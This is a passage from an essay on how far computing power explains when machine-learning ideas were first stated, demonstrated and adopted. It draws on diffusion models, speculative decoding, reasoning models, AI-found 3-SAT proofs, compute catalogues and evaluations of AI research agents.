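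The group would also have needed a suitable network design. Both later teams used networks related to the U-Net, a design for segmenting medical images that was published two months after the diffusion paper. The 2020 network also used self-attention and the Transformer's position encoding, which both came from work done after the diffusion paper.

Researchers were also using a measure poorly suited to making pictures. The 2015 team judged its models mainly by the probability they gave to real data. Diffusion models were still behind by that measure in 2020, when they needed up to 3.75 bits per colour value to encode CIFAR-10 pictures and a Transformer needed 2.80. Training directly for probability improved the figure slightly, to 3.70, but made the pictures much worse. FID, a measure that gave the better pictures better scores, dates from 2017. GANs were meanwhile producing impressive images,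 so there was little reason to work on a slower method with no record of success.

Diffusion spread quickly once it produced good pictures. OpenAI's first DALL·E, from January 2021, made pictures with a Transformer and a variant of the variational autoencoder, but DALL·E 2 used diffusion. Analytics India Magazine's *The Physics of AI Art* names DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, all based on diffusion, as the highlights of generative AI in 2022. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were also using the method for video, protein design and weather forecasting by 2024.

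### What the two coincidences say about compute

If several teams know the same idea and are waiting for hardware that can run it, they should demonstrate it at about the same time once the hardware arrives. With the variational autoencoder, the clear coincidence was in the first statement of the idea. Enough compute had been available for years by then, and the recent change was in theory. Diffusion models had a near-coincidence at about the stage the compute-driven view predicts, but one team's use of the other's results explains it at least as well.

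A later collaboration makes the teams even harder to count separately. Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Diffusion models*, credits a 2020 article with making these ideas popular. Song, Ermon, Sohl-Dickstein and Kingma were among its authors, so people who wrote the 2013, 2015 and 2019 papers were by then working together.

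## Speculative decoding and reasoning models: parallel work since 2022

Speculative decoding, a way of making large language models generate text faster, is a better case for the compute-driven view than the variational autoencoder, which was also described by two teams but whose timing had little to do with computing power. Two teams published speculative decoding about two months apart in the winter of 2022–23, after very large models had become expensive to run, and the method is of little use without such models. The later teams that built reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 already knew that OpenAI had succeeded, so the timing of their work is less of a coincidence.

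### How a small model speeds up a large one

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory. If a single A100, a common AI chip in 2022, could hold a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, fetching them would take about 70 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take less than half a millisecond. The chip could therefore process several tokens in almost the same time as one, but the model can't start on the fifth token until it has produced the fourth.

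Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing. A small, fast draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model then processes all of them in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for a token x and p(x) the large model's. The program goes through the draft in order and accepts each token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

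At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so "cat" comes out 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "dog" 20% of the time, and the program always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "cat" and replaces it with "dog", the only word that is more probable under the large model than under the draft model. "Dog" therefore comes out 40% of the time. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, so the speedup does not reduce quality.

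The acceptance rate in this example is 80%. If it stays at that level and the draft model writes four tokens, each pass of the large model produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

The 1 is there because every pass yields at least one token. If the program rejects the first guess, it still has the replacement, and if it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities without another pass. If the draft model takes 5% as long per token as the large one, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so the program generates text about 2.8 times as fast.

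The method increases the amount of arithmetic. In this example, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 50% more work per token than usual. Generation is still faster because the chip would otherwise have been idle while data arrived from memory. This is consistent with *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey of the method, which found that most versions give larger speed-ups on high-performance GPUs.

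### From translation to chatbots

*Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) already contained much of the idea of speculative decoding. Its method predicted several tokens at once and kept the longest run that a scoring model confirmed. On translation and image sharpening, this cut the number of steps by up to half with no loss of quality, or by up to a factor of seven with slightly worse results. Shazeer and Uszkoreit had co-written the Transformer paper the year before, and the Transformer can check the predictions quickly because it processes many positions in parallel.

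*A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the 2018 method the "initial attempt" at speculative decoding. That method used a cruder check than the acceptance rule above, accepting a guess only if it matched the token that the model rated most probable. This is fine for a translator that always picks the top choice, but chatbots usually draw tokens at random to vary their answers, so they need the acceptance rule.

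Another team's paper, *Speculative Decoding* (2022), dates from March 2022, though some of its wording may be from a later revision. It describes itself as the first to explicitly apply speculative execution to models that turn one sequence into another. In speculative execution, a processor starts work before it is clear whether that work will be needed. In November 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) presented a method that leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged and works on existing models without retraining. The method made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, two to three times faster. In February 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

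Chen and colleagues said they had worked on the same core idea as Leviathan's team, concurrently and independently. This is believable, since two months is a short time to copy a method, adapt it to a model of that size and write it up. But Chen's team was at DeepMind and Leviathan's was at Google, two companies with the same parent, and the 2018 paper also came mostly from Google. The two teams may well have shared assumptions about what was worth trying, even if nobody passed on the idea itself.

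So the first statement of the exact version of the method seems to be a real multiple discovery, and computing power helps explain its date. A way to speed up a 70-billion-parameter model isn't worth much until someone has such a model and wants to use it a lot. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and by 2022 several companies were paying to run similar models. ChatGPT can't have been the cause, because it came out in the same month as Leviathan's paper.

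In this explanation, however, large models increased the need for the idea, whereas the compute-driven view usually says that ideas arrive when computing power makes them possible. Speculative decoding didn't require a fast machine. Anyone with two small language models could have checked that the rule works, and the statistical trick behind it, rejection sampling, dates from 1951. The 2018 paper also shows that some people wanted faster decoding well before models became enormous. Large models made the problem more pressing, and more people then worked on it. Compute therefore influenced when people had the idea, which it did not do in the history of backpropagation, but this is a weaker claim than saying that compute set the date.

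### Three reasoning models in four months

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. Its reported score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, was 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model. Two Chinese models with similar scores, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, came out on 20 January 2025.

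Both Chinese teams published their methods, and these are remarkably alike. The model tries each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. For mathematics it compares them with the known solution, and for code it runs tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

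If one attempt in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Moonshot also subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation. It used a different formula to keep the model from changing too much in one step, and it added a bonus for short correct answers and a penalty for long ones.

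Before 2025, many researchers expected reasoning models to need extra components, such as a second network to grade every step or a tree search over possible arguments, like the search used in Go programs. Moonshot left both out, and DeepSeek tried them but reported that neither worked well enough to keep.

| Model | Starting point for reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
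| o1 (OpenAI) | Not published | 74.4% | 94.8% |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | Base model, with no worked examples | 71.0% | 95.9% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Base model and a few thousand worked examples | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Model warmed up on a small set of worked examples | 77.5% | 96.2% |

The companies reported these scores themselves, for one attempt per problem. The gap between R1 and k1.5 on the AIME is less than one question out of 30. Kimi k1.5 could reason about images as well as text, while R1 handled only text, used a mixture of experts and had weights that anyone could download.

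R1-Zero is the most informative of the four because DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% and its chains of thought grew longer. Because the method is so simple, one might ask why nobody had made it work at this scale years earlier.

Computing power is part of the answer. In the formula above, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets hard problems right some of the time, which in practice meant one that took a lot of compute to train. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, it reached only 47% on the AIME. The reinforcement learning itself took much less compute than training the base model. DeepSeek later put it at about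 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, including data preparation, or about 5% of the base model's 2.8 million.

### What OpenAI gave away

R1 and k1.5 came out on the same day, so neither team can have learned its method from the other's report. They are a weaker example of multiple discovery than this suggests, because both teams had known about o1 for four months. DeepSeek's report credits o1 with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought.

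OpenAI had published no algorithm, training data or parameter count, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, but its announcement still revealed a great deal. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model's long chain of thought, and it included a few complete chains as examples. It also published two graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on training and on thinking, though the compute axes had no numbers.

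Suppose a laboratory has ten promising directions, each takes a month to try, and only one works. Trying them in random order takes five and a half months on average. If a rival's announcement identifies the right one, the search takes a month. The announcement also changes how people interpret failure. The first attempts at a new training method usually go badly, and a team may reasonably give up unless it knows somebody has succeeded, in which case it will look for its own mistake.

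Nobody released a comparable model in the months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, though information about an OpenAI reasoning project had been leaking to the press since late 2023. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, Alibaba released one eight days later, and Google followed in December.

On the other hand, ten weeks is very little time for a team starting from nothing. DeepSeek had published its group-average formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The team was already working in the right area and might have reached something like R1 without OpenAI, perhaps six months or a year later, though that timing is a guess. The laboratories' internal results as of 11 September 2024 would settle the matter, but they haven't published them.

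There may also have been a more direct connection. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it hadn't done so deliberately, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1 and k1.5 seem to have been independent of each other in their details but dependent on o1 for their direction. They are good evidence that several laboratories had the skill and hardware to build a reasoning model by late 2024, but much weaker evidence about how many would have thought of doing so without o1.

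### Two refutations on one Monday

In October 2026 two laboratories reached the same result about 3-SAT before either had published it. 3-SAT is a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so the exponent always grows at least in proportion to n.

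This is false. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows roughly as

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is about 65,000 and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, so the result matters for theory but not for solving actual puzzles. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra switches.

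OpenAI released its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own later that day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, released the proof with results on the Kakeya conjecture and quantum chromodynamics, and called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into understanding.

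The same-day release is the most striking part of the story but probably the least informative, because Anthropic had held its algorithm for ten days and a laboratory with a finished result has a strong reason to publish within hours of a rival. Another same-day release came in November, with proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P versus NP that concerns the arithmetic needed to compute polynomials. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ in some important steps.

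The dates of discovery would be more informative. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's model also found its algorithm on 16 October. It gives no source, but it relays a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Ten days before the release is 16 October, so the claim is at least about right. Anthropic is the only source for its own date, but it is hard to see how the company could have produced a full paper and a machine-checked proof in the few hours after OpenAI's release.

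If both dates are correct, a problem that had been open for 27 years was solved twice within a day or so. Two dates picked at random from those 27 years would fall within ten days of each other about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation, and the two discoveries must have had common causes.

There are many possible explanations. The two models were presumably trained on much the same mathematics, including most of what people had written about 3-SAT. Their developers train them in similar ways, hire from the same small group of researchers and compete to solve the same famous problems. "No human input" describes the run that found the algorithm, so a person may still have chosen the problem. Both papers give the same formula for the running time, which might mean that the models used similar methods, or just that the natural approach produces that formula.

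Computing power belongs on the list too, since neither company could have trained such a model a few years earlier. But the run itself used only fourteen million tokens, or roughly ten million words, which is a trivial amount of computing for a company that serves millions of users. The model was the expensive part, and it depended on text, training methods and human choices about what to work on, as well as compute. Because the two laboratories had all of these at about the same time, we can't tell from their agreement which one determined the date.

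Simpler proofs followed quickly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another from a month later. These don't count as further discoveries of the same result, because the people who wrote them could read the original proofs. R1 and k1.5 are a milder case, because their developers had a graph and a few examples to work from rather than a proof.

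Researchers working in parallel can share more than the two laboratories did. In July 2026 an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers proved the same cryptography result. The student and the pair may have worked separately, but Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that both had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways. A sociologist in 1922 could assume that two inventors in different cities were thinking independently, but that assumption is no longer safe when both consult the same model.

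## Which of the three dates computing power explains

Computing power explains when people demonstrated ideas at scale better than it explains when they stated or adopted them. Even for demonstrations, a lack of computing power was the main obstacle in only a few of the cases below, and there were usually other obstacles too. Most of these dates have plausible alternatives, so the table gives one defensible choice for each.

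| Idea | First statement | Demonstration at scale | Spread | Wait for a demonstration, and what was missing | Wait for adoption, and what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified units | 1969 | 2012 | By about 2014 | 43 years: attention, and willingness to use a function with a corner | About 2 years: a change of habit |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 2012 | By about 2014 | 42 years: interest and confidence, later also data and compute | About 2 years: little |
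| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 | By about 2014 | 32 years: compute, labelled photographs, training methods | About 2 years: little |
| Residual connections | 1997, in the LSTM | 2015 | Soon after 2015 | 18 years: a use for very deep networks, batch normalisation | Short: little |
| Variational autoencoder | 2013 | None clear | Research tool by 2020 | Unclear: sharp pictures | Unclear |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 6 years: a suitable network, a better measure of quality, interest, some compute | 1 year: little |
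| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | By about 2020 | None | 3 years: larger models and the money to train them |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | 2017 | 2024–25, in open models | None | 7–8 years: software, fast networks, a reason to give up dense models |
| Speculative decoding | 2022 | 2022–23 | Not dated | A few months at most: little | Unknown |
| Reasoning models | January 2025 | September 2024 | From late 2024 | None: the demonstration came first | A few months: knowledge that it would work |

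AlexNet's win in 2012 is the demonstration for rectified units, backpropagation and convolutional networks, so those three rows are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The waits also look much shorter for recent ideas. The four ideas from before 2000 took between 18 and 43 years to reach a demonstration, and none of the later ones with a clear demonstration took more than six. Part of the difference is an illusion, because an idea from 2017 that needs thirty years can't be in the table yet, but part is probably real. The researchers who described the Transformer worked at Google and had the chips to test it, so the description and the demonstration came out in the same paper.

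OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o1 without publishing a method, and its competitors were the first to describe one. The demonstration therefore came before the statement, which reverses the usual order. This may become common as laboratories publish less, and the date of a first statement will then depend partly on a company's publication policy.

### What it costs to introduce an idea

The best evidence about first statements comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a different person from the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize). Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that went into the training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or of the earlier models they were based on. For each one he went back to the original paper, estimated the compute used to train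 every model in it, and added up the results. Some examples:

| Innovation | Date | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary marking of word positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ |

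Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation. Eight of these do a mathematically identical calculation more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check whether the answers were as good. Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if experiments had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, a standard AI chip.

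If half of the methods in two leading models came from experiments no bigger than one 2019 training run, lack of compute can't have kept most researchers from thinking of those methods. This is a problem for the claim that compute determines when people have ideas.

However, the half that would have survived consists mostly of older innovations. Among the innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more compute than GPT-2's training did. Cheaper chips can't account for this growth, since the compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Over nine years, that would multiply compute by about ten, while the growth rate for innovations would multiply it by about 4,000, so researchers must have been spending far more.

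It's not clear that the papers needed as much compute as they used. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more compute in their papers, and people with a large cluster will use it. Chinchilla scaling is a finding about how models behave as they grow, so it needed big experiments. Many of the other ideas might have worked with less compute, and Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and give up on unpromising ones sooner.

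Several of the innovations that took negligible arithmetic still used a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for splitting a model across many chips used a cluster as fast as about 480 H100s. Someone with a single chip could have worked out the method on paper, but would have had no reason to. Similarly, large models created the need for speculative decoding. Compute seems to affect when ideas are first stated mainly by creating a need for them.

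Barnett could count only the experiments that people reported, so his figures leave out failed attempts and early exploration. A successful paper may follow dozens of abandoned attempts, so the compute people used is higher than his figures, possibly by a lot.

He also counted only the research that introduced each innovation. Checking that an innovation still works at scale often takes much more compute, sometimes spread over several later papers. His figures therefore mostly measure the compute needed to first state an idea and support it with some experiments, and we can learn little from them about the compute needed to show that it works at scale. Under the GPT-2 limit, people could have stated about half of these ideas, but they might never have learned which ones were worth using in a model the size of Llama 3.

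A few rows in the catalogue mix the dates. DeepSeek's 2024 check of a method for training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text has its own entry, although another team introduced the method in 2022. Mixture of experts appears only in DeepSeek's January 2024 version, seven years after Google demonstrated its sparse form. These entries make recent ideas appear to need more computing power, because they record later stages of older ideas.

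### Ideas that look bad in small models

If compute determines when ideas are demonstrated, it should matter most for ideas whose benefits appear only in large models. Sanderson and colleagues call these compute-dependent advances, and contrast them with compute-independent ones, which help at every size. They note that someone may conceive a compute-dependent idea in a small experiment, since the label refers to where its main benefits appear. This difference between conceiving an idea and seeing its main benefits is the same as the one between a first statement and a demonstration.

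To test their classification, they trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They recorded the ordinary model's final loss, then counted how many steps a modified model needed to reach it. A modified model that needed only 25,000 steps would have a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the lowest loss the modified model reached.

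| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales the signals for each token) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary marking of word positions | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (moves less data through the GPU's memory) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (shares keys and values to save memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
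| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some of the others) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They had classed the first three changes as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320, but it does the same arithmetic faster, so it hardly shows up in this measure.

Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model and made almost no difference in the larger one, which is what we would expect if its benefits grow with scale. But neither compute-dependent change ever helped, so an advantage at larger sizes is still an assumption. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes also shrank by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, which doesn't fit that label well.

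The figures are also inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the ordinary model's 3.542, so by the definition above its gain should be at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The results for multi-query attention have the same discrepancy. Sanderson and colleagues also lacked the resources to test mixtures of experts, one of their main examples.

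The better evidence for the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent ideas is Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers and LSTMs, which fitted curves over a much wider range of compute. If the distinction is roughly right, only compute-dependent ideas should have to wait for hardware. Convolutional networks fit this prediction, but rectified units, which helped even in small networks, still waited until 2012.

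### Could someone have trained GPT-2 in 2005?

The blogger Dynomight (2023), in *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?*, tried to work out when hardware first allowed a well-known language model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute GPT-2 took. Dynomight found estimates from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations and settled on 10²¹. The fastest computer of 2005 was BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. By November of that year it ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. So the training would have taken

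10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

The answer is 8 days with the lowest estimate for GPT-2 and 103 days with the highest. GPT-2 came out 14 years later, so by this reckoning it could have been built much earlier.

The speed in Dynomight's estimate is optimistic. According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers, BlueGene/L had a theoretical peak of 367 trillion operations a second and reached 280.6 trillion on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations. The estimate uses the Linpack speed, so it assumes that training would have run at 76% of the peak. Supercomputers get unusually close to their peak on Linpack, and according to the machine's record at HPC Challenge, another set of tests, its Linpack program was custom coded for the processors. At 20% of the peak, the training run would have taken more than five months.

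Dividing the work would also have been hard. BlueGene/L got its speed from 131,072 processors, each capable of only 2.8 billion operations a second. Several standard ways of splitting a large language model's training across many chips, listed in Barnett's catalogue, date from 2018 or later. Programmers who could run weapons simulations on such a machine might have found their own solution, but developing one would have been a research project.

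One of Dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough data. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text from more than eight million web documents, which Reddit users had in effect selected. Reddit began only in 2005, so that filter wasn't available, but a search company could have found another way to pick out decent pages. The amount of text was probably less of a problem, because Google was already collecting large quantities for its translation system.

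The methods missing in 2005 are a much bigger objection. Dynomight lists the Transformer, layer normalisation, modern tokenizers and the Adam training algorithm, among others. The obvious choice in 2005 would have been an LSTM. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves hold that far, an LSTM would need very roughly a thousand times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10²¹ operations. Training would then take about a century instead of 41 days. That figure is a long extrapolation, but even if an LSTM needed only 30 times as much compute, training would take more than three years on the world's fastest computer.

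The existence of BlueGene/L shows that the raw arithmetic was available in 2005, but it does not show that GPT-2 was feasible then. If the Transformer is counted as a prerequisite, GPT-2 became feasible in 2017 at the earliest, so OpenAI was at most two years late.

The same calculation, applied to the Transformer, is harder to reconcile with the compute-driven view. Barnett estimates that all the training runs reported in the 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. BlueGene/L could have done that in 40 hours at Dynomight's speed, or in about six days at 20% of its peak. Training AlexNet would have taken it less than half an hour at the higher speed. Hardware for both demonstrations existed years beforehand, but it belonged to people whose priority was nuclear weapons. For an ordinary research group, the feasible date was much later, because it depended on how much computing power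 the group could devote to many failed attempts.

Dynomight starts with the obvious answers, that nobody had the methods and that the laboratory wasn't interested in AI, and asks why. Dynomight's explanation is that in 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost or how good it might be. Cheaper compute let people try slightly larger models. Promising results attracted more people and money, which led to more ideas. Dynomight contrasts this with the moon landing, where the physics was known well enough in 1961 to justify an enormous investment in a distant goal.

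The argument includes a thought experiment in which civilisation collapses and, a thousand years later, its descendants rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember only that 10²¹ operations are enough to train a useful model of text. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did. That seems right, and it implies that confidence in the result was one of the things we lacked. But the loop also gives compute a larger role than the table suggests. If easier experiments attract the people who have the ideas, then some of the waits for "interest" or "methods" were partly waits for compute.

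Potter's 2026 study did the same kind of exercise on a much larger set, estimating feasible dates for 166 inventions. A serious weakness is that an AI model supplied the dates. The model was trained on histories written with hindsight, and a historian who knows that an invention succeeded will naturally look for whatever part arrived just before it. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, might give different dates. Potter's dates also refer to a version that works, even if it isn't useful. That standard is closer to Fukushima's five-digit network of 1980 than to AlexNet. The dates can help show whether people were slow to build a first version, but not whether they were slow to build one that beat the alternatives.

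People at the time aren't reliable judges either. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, quotes the AI researcher Donald Michie, who wrote in 1970 that his colleagues largely agreed that "the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Gwern thinks the hardware of the day fell short by at least six orders of magnitude. A 1962 computer could have run the backpropagation experiments of 1986, so the machines of 1970 were powerful enough for developing the idea, but they were far too weak to show it working at scale.

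### Price, software, belief and habit

*Timing Technology* is mostly about startups, but it has the best examples of ideas that came long before there was a market for them. Gwern's main observation is that technologists are often right about what will happen and wrong about when. The MIT Media Lab and the company General Magic described something like the smartphone in the 1980s, but it was Apple and Google that profited from the idea, two decades later.

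If two headset developers are right, high prices delayed virtual reality for decades before 2007, and neglect delayed it afterwards. Jaron Lanier, who worked on early headsets, blames the price of sensors, displays and batteries, and says that companies spent huge sums on consumer versions without success. No headset project could have brought these prices down alone. Small, sharp screens became cheap because manufacturers were making billions of smartphones, much as video games paid for the chips that later trained AlexNet. But Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that someone could have built its product for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008. He thinks nobody did because nobody was paying attention.

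Adoption in machine learning has a similar mixture of causes. Computing power affects it mainly through its cost. Developers will switch to a new method if the savings are worth the trouble, and the savings grow with the amount they spend on computing. This helps explain why most large open models use mixtures of experts while few small ones do. But cost can't explain why the method took seven years to be adopted, since it promised savings from the start. A better explanation is that a mixture of experts was much harder to set up than a copy of AlexNet.

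Doubt can delay a method even when the hardware and software are ready. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people expected diminishing returns from making language models as large as GPT-3, and that most were surprised when the benefits kept growing. Google had invented the Transformer and designed its own AI chips, yet OpenAI was the first to train a language model that large. OpenAI was more willing to bet that a bigger model would be worth the money, and a difference in hardware is unlikely to explain why it was first.

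Habit seems to matter less once there is a clear public result. Sigmoid units lasted for decades, then disappeared from image recognition soon after AlexNet. The waits for adoption in the table are short, except for the method that was hardest to install. This fits poorly with the view that computing power explains when methods are adopted. The Transformer fits that view better because its advantage grows with model size, but most developers switched to it within three years because it was already better at the sizes they used.

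Gwern suggests that investors retry good ideas that have failed, either at longer and longer intervals or each time the cost of computing falls tenfold. Researchers could do the same with old papers. Few want to spend a career repeating other people's failures, but a machine might do it cheaply.

### Can AI research agents shorten the wait?

AI agents can now run many experiments without supervision, so they might find and test neglected ideas, or they might only add more untested ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best measurement so far, tested 20 models on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model to a new task. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same for all models, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited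 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of compute and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

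This should shorten the wait for a demonstration when the obstacle is that nobody has tried the idea. For example, an agent could have tested rectified units for very little money.

It's less clear that agents will come up with the ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined published methods, and some altered one of those methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published methods and only 8% altered one. Invention may not be worthwhile with forty hours on one chip, and the new 3-SAT algorithms show that AI can produce new ideas elsewhere. The skill that matters for rescuing old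 ideas is combining published methods.

Choosing which ideas deserve a test is a separate skill, and *TasteVal* doesn't measure it, because the problems came ready-made. Other studies suggest that models are worse at it:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.
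- *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that AI-generated ideas cover a much narrower range than human ones.
- In TASTE, a set of 92 choices between safety research proposals that Anthropic published in August 2026, models agreed with experienced researchers about 60% of the time. Human researchers agreed with them about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

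Agents' disagreement with what people published isn't necessarily a fault, since the hope is that they will find what people overlooked. But when Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without telling them who wrote each one, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. Most of the study's models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

Agents also seem prone to believing that small improvements are real. The best human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied from run to run, and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that writes up every apparent gain will produce first statements much faster than anyone can check them. The problems also had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems,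 the multiplier of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

A single *TasteVal* attempt, though limited to one chip, provides enough computing power for an agent with the right idea to have shown that the Transformer works. If an H100 runs at 30% of its rated speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 40 hours, as many as all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used. That would not have been enough to do the same for DeepSeek's 2024 version of mixture of experts, whose original experiments used nearly 3,000 times as many.

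## How mixing the dates changes the count of simultaneous discoveries

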